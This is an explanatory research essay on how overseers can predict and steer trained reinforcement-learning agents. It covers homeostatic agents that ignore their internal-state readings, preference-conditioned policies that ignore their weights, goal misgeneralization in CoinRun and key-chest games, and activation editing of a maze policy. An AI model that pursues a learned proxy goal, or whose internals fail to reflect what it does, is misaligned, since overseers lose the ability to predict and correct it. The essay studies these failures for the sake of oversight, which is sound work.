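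This works only if the policy uses its internal-state readings. Suppose an agent's energy was always low at dawn during training, and it learned to leave for food at first light. On ordinary days, the display shows "hungry" at dawn and the agent leaves, as the overseer predicted. One night, the overseer fills the agent's energy store to keep it in the next day. At dawn the display shows "sated", but the agent still leaves for food. The overseer resets the reading and then raises it to a surplus, but neither change has any effect because the policy gives that input no weight. Months of correct predictions could not have revealed this, because hunger and dawn had always coincided.

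If an agent relies only partly on its internal-state reading, that reading can be a poor guide to its behavior when other inputs conflict with it. In the invented table from the section on testing, hunger raised the probability of going to food by 0.07 and the cue raised it by 0.57. If the two usual combinations of hunger and cue are equally common, an overseer who predicts from hunger alone is right 82% of the time in those cases. When hunger and the cue disagree, the overseer's accuracy falls to 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

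### A false reading

If the policy relies on its energy reading, an overseer can steer the agent by falsifying that reading. As in the shift test described earlier, subtracting 0.3 from the reading makes the agent hold its real energy about 0.3 higher, so a constant offset has the same effect as changing the set point.

However, the offset doesn't change the levels at which the agent dies. In Yoshida's bandit, the agent dies of surplus when its energy reaches 1. At a real energy of 0.8, it would read 0.5 and act as if it had 0.5 units to spare instead of 0.2.

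### A new set point after training

Changing the set point after training usually has no effect on the agent's behavior. In Yoshida and Man's agents, for example, the network observes the outside world and the internal state, but the set point appears only in the reward. The reward no longer changes the weights once training ends, so a new set point cannot affect the policy.

Suppose a designer expects a food shortage and raises the set point in Yoshida's bandit from 0 to 0.3 so that the agent will build up a reserve. Under the new drive, a meal at an energy of 0 is worth 0.3² − 0.18² = 0.0576 instead of −0.0144. But the trained agent still keeps its energy near 0, even if it uses its energy reading perfectly. A display that calculates hunger from the new set point would show a deficit of about 0.3 for as long as the agent runs.

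If the agent is still learning, the new reward will gradually change its policy, but that amounts to retraining. For an immediate effect, the policy has to receive either the set point or the distance from it.

An agent that receives the distance x − h* as input responds to a new set point h* exactly as it would to an offset in the reading. In Yoshida's bandit the set point is 0, so the energy level and the distance are equal throughout training. Whether a later change to the set point affects the policy depends only on whether the simulator's code calculates the level or the distance. The agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* uses distances, so a new set point should affect its choices immediately. Its learned model of the body may then make errors, because the same distance now corresponds to a different level.

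Giving the network the level and the set point as separate inputs works only if the set point varied during training. The first layer computes

```
W·x + V·h* + b
```

If the set point h* never changes during training, V·h* + b is constant, so training does not teach V how to respond to other set points. If h* is always 0, the training signal for V is also 0, and V keeps its random starting values. Changing the set point to 0.3 after training would then add random amounts to the network's activity.

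In other kinds of agent, the set point is part of the running controller. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) compares simulated agents that have a fixed energy set point of 0.7 with agents in which a "cortisol-like" stress signal can move that set point while they act.

### A new weight for a need

A designer can also change how much each need counts in the reward and retrain the agent, as Yoshida and colleagues did when they gave the quadruped's blue nutrient more weight. But the new policy may again rely on a correlated cue.

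Multi-objective reinforcement learning can avoid the retraining. The reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and a set of weights w combines them into a single score. The policy π(a | s, w) takes the weights as input along with the situation s. The aim, according to *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), is a policy that a user can steer by changing w at test time. *PCHC* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots, draws the weights at random during training and joins them to the robot's other observations.

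But a network can ignore its preference weights just as it can ignore an energy reading. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested this in three games, including a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). They gave a trained agent 30 sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the agent's return on that objective. The correlation is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return and −1 if it always brings a lower one. They also calculated expected utility, a standard score for how well the best of an agent's solutions would satisfy a range of weightings.

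| Game | Rank correlation for each objective | Expected utility, weights as input | Expected utility, ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 | 5.82 | 5.68 |
| MOBA | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Snake | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 | 1.97 | 1.99 |

The ordinary PPO agent can't respond to the weights, but it has the higher expected utility in two of the three games. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses lowered the return from corpses, the opposite of what a user would intend. Steering worked best in Tetris. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, the agent began rotating its pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to its LSTM.

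An experimenter could measure how well the set point steers the agent in the same way, by assigning 30 set points and recording the average energy the agent maintains at each. The slope matters as well as the rank correlation, because the correlation can be 1 even if the energy moves by only 0.01 for every 0.1 change in the set point.

Even if a designer draws preference weights from a wide range, the network may learn from only a narrow one, because some algorithms relabel each episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. Relabeling then replaces all the requested weights with the narrow range of trade-offs that early falls produce.

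A safer option is to apply the weights outside the learned network. *Reward Bases*, a model of reward learning in the brain, learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the animal's physiological state. The model reproduces the immediate change in rats' dopamine responses after they have eaten their fill of one food, which standard temporal-difference learning can't explain. A designer could do something similar with Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent by doubling the Q-values of its water module. The agent would then favor water more strongly, even if no module used the agent's internal readings. So a designer may be able to steer an agent even when the readings don't predict its behavior.

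### Agents that learned a different goal

No homeostatic study discussed here changes a trained agent's set point while keeping its weights fixed. The nearest evidence comes from agents without a simulated body. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent still acts capably but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. The agent that walks to food at dawn even when its store is full is a homeostatic example of this.

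Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, usually in the upper right corner, agents still relied on that location even when the cheese's position varied within a small region around the corner during training. Moving the reward far from its usual place in a few levels may therefore teach an agent more than moving it slightly in many, though the two games differ in other ways too.

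In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Keys are useless once there are no chests left to open, much as food is useless above the set point. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with twice as many chests as keys and tested them with the proportions reversed. In the tests, the agents made detours to collect every key before they opened the last chest. Occasionally they also tried to reach the keys shown in their inventory in the corner of the screen, mistaking the closest thing in that game to an internal variable for more keys.

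An agent's value estimate can fail to predict its behavior. In CoinRun, the value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. The value estimate tracked the wall rather than the coin, while the policy had learned to move right.

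*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends choosing training environments by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose hunger and dawn point to different actions in 1% of episodes, and following the dawn in those episodes loses 10 points. The average loss is only 0.1 points, which training could easily leave uncorrected, but the worst-case regret is 10. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the environment, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

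### Editing the goal inside the network

If the designer's variable doesn't control the agent, something else in the network might. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely move where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

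They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen location. The agent often went there, but it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. A homeostatic agent that doesn't use its energy reading might have a similar internal signal for "go to food", but the overseer would have to find that signal before using it to steer the agent.

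Editing a goal may not change an agent's behaviour, even at a place in the network where the goal can be read. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. Probes recovered the goal's approximate location, but patching a single layer at the probed positions didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

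The maps decoded from the model's activity helped explain its mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. But for every grid size, the real grid predicted the model's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did. The model also made wrong moves toward objects that only looked useful. When a key opened nothing, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key.

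### What past behavior can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an observer can predict an agent's actions in new conditions from its past behavior. They assume that the agent acts optimally according to an internal world model that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training. Several models can fit the same observations but lead to different actions after an intervention.

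Their result gives a simple condition for the dawn example. Suppose that the agent was sated in a share p of training situations, whatever it did. When it was sated, resting succeeded 90% of the time and foraging failed 90% of the time. The overseer now holds its energy at "sated". The observations rule out foraging only if

```
P(sated, resting succeeds) + P(sated, foraging fails) > 1
0.9p + 0.9p > 1,   so   p > 0.56
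```

If the agent was sated less often than that, some model that fits all the observations still predicts that it would go out for food. Its behavior when sated may have looked sensible, but there were too few such cases to determine what it would do under the clamp.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavior nor activations can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stave off hunger. This ambiguity makes it hard to name an agent's goal, but an overseer of a homeostatic agent can clamp each internal-state reading and measure how the action probabilities change without naming one. The results apply only to the situations the overseer has tested.

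### Does the route matter if the body stays healthy?

One could object that it doesn't matter what the policy responds to as long as the body stays within its limits. Someone who only needs to know whether the agent's energy will stay within 0.2 of the set point can learn that from its record. Cues can even improve regulation, as the ethanol signal did for Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent.

This view is reasonable while conditions stay the same. The earlier agent eats five meals in every twelve steps by a clock, in a version of Yoshida's bandit where food never fails. If its body starts to burn 0.055 units per step instead of 0.05, it starves after about 200 steps. An agent that uses its energy reading would eat about 10% more often and survive.

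Errors can also become irreversible. Yoshida and Man call a body *vulnerable* if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it. In their two-dimensional field, an agent too low on energy to move can't recover by itself, even if its usual cue becomes reliable again.

Steering causes the same kind of mismatch, because the overseer changes the body without changing the clock. If the overseer adds 0.3 units of energy to the agent that eats by the clock, its energy stays 0.3 higher from then on, and the fourth addition kills it. An agent that uses its energy reading would skip two or three meals after each addition.
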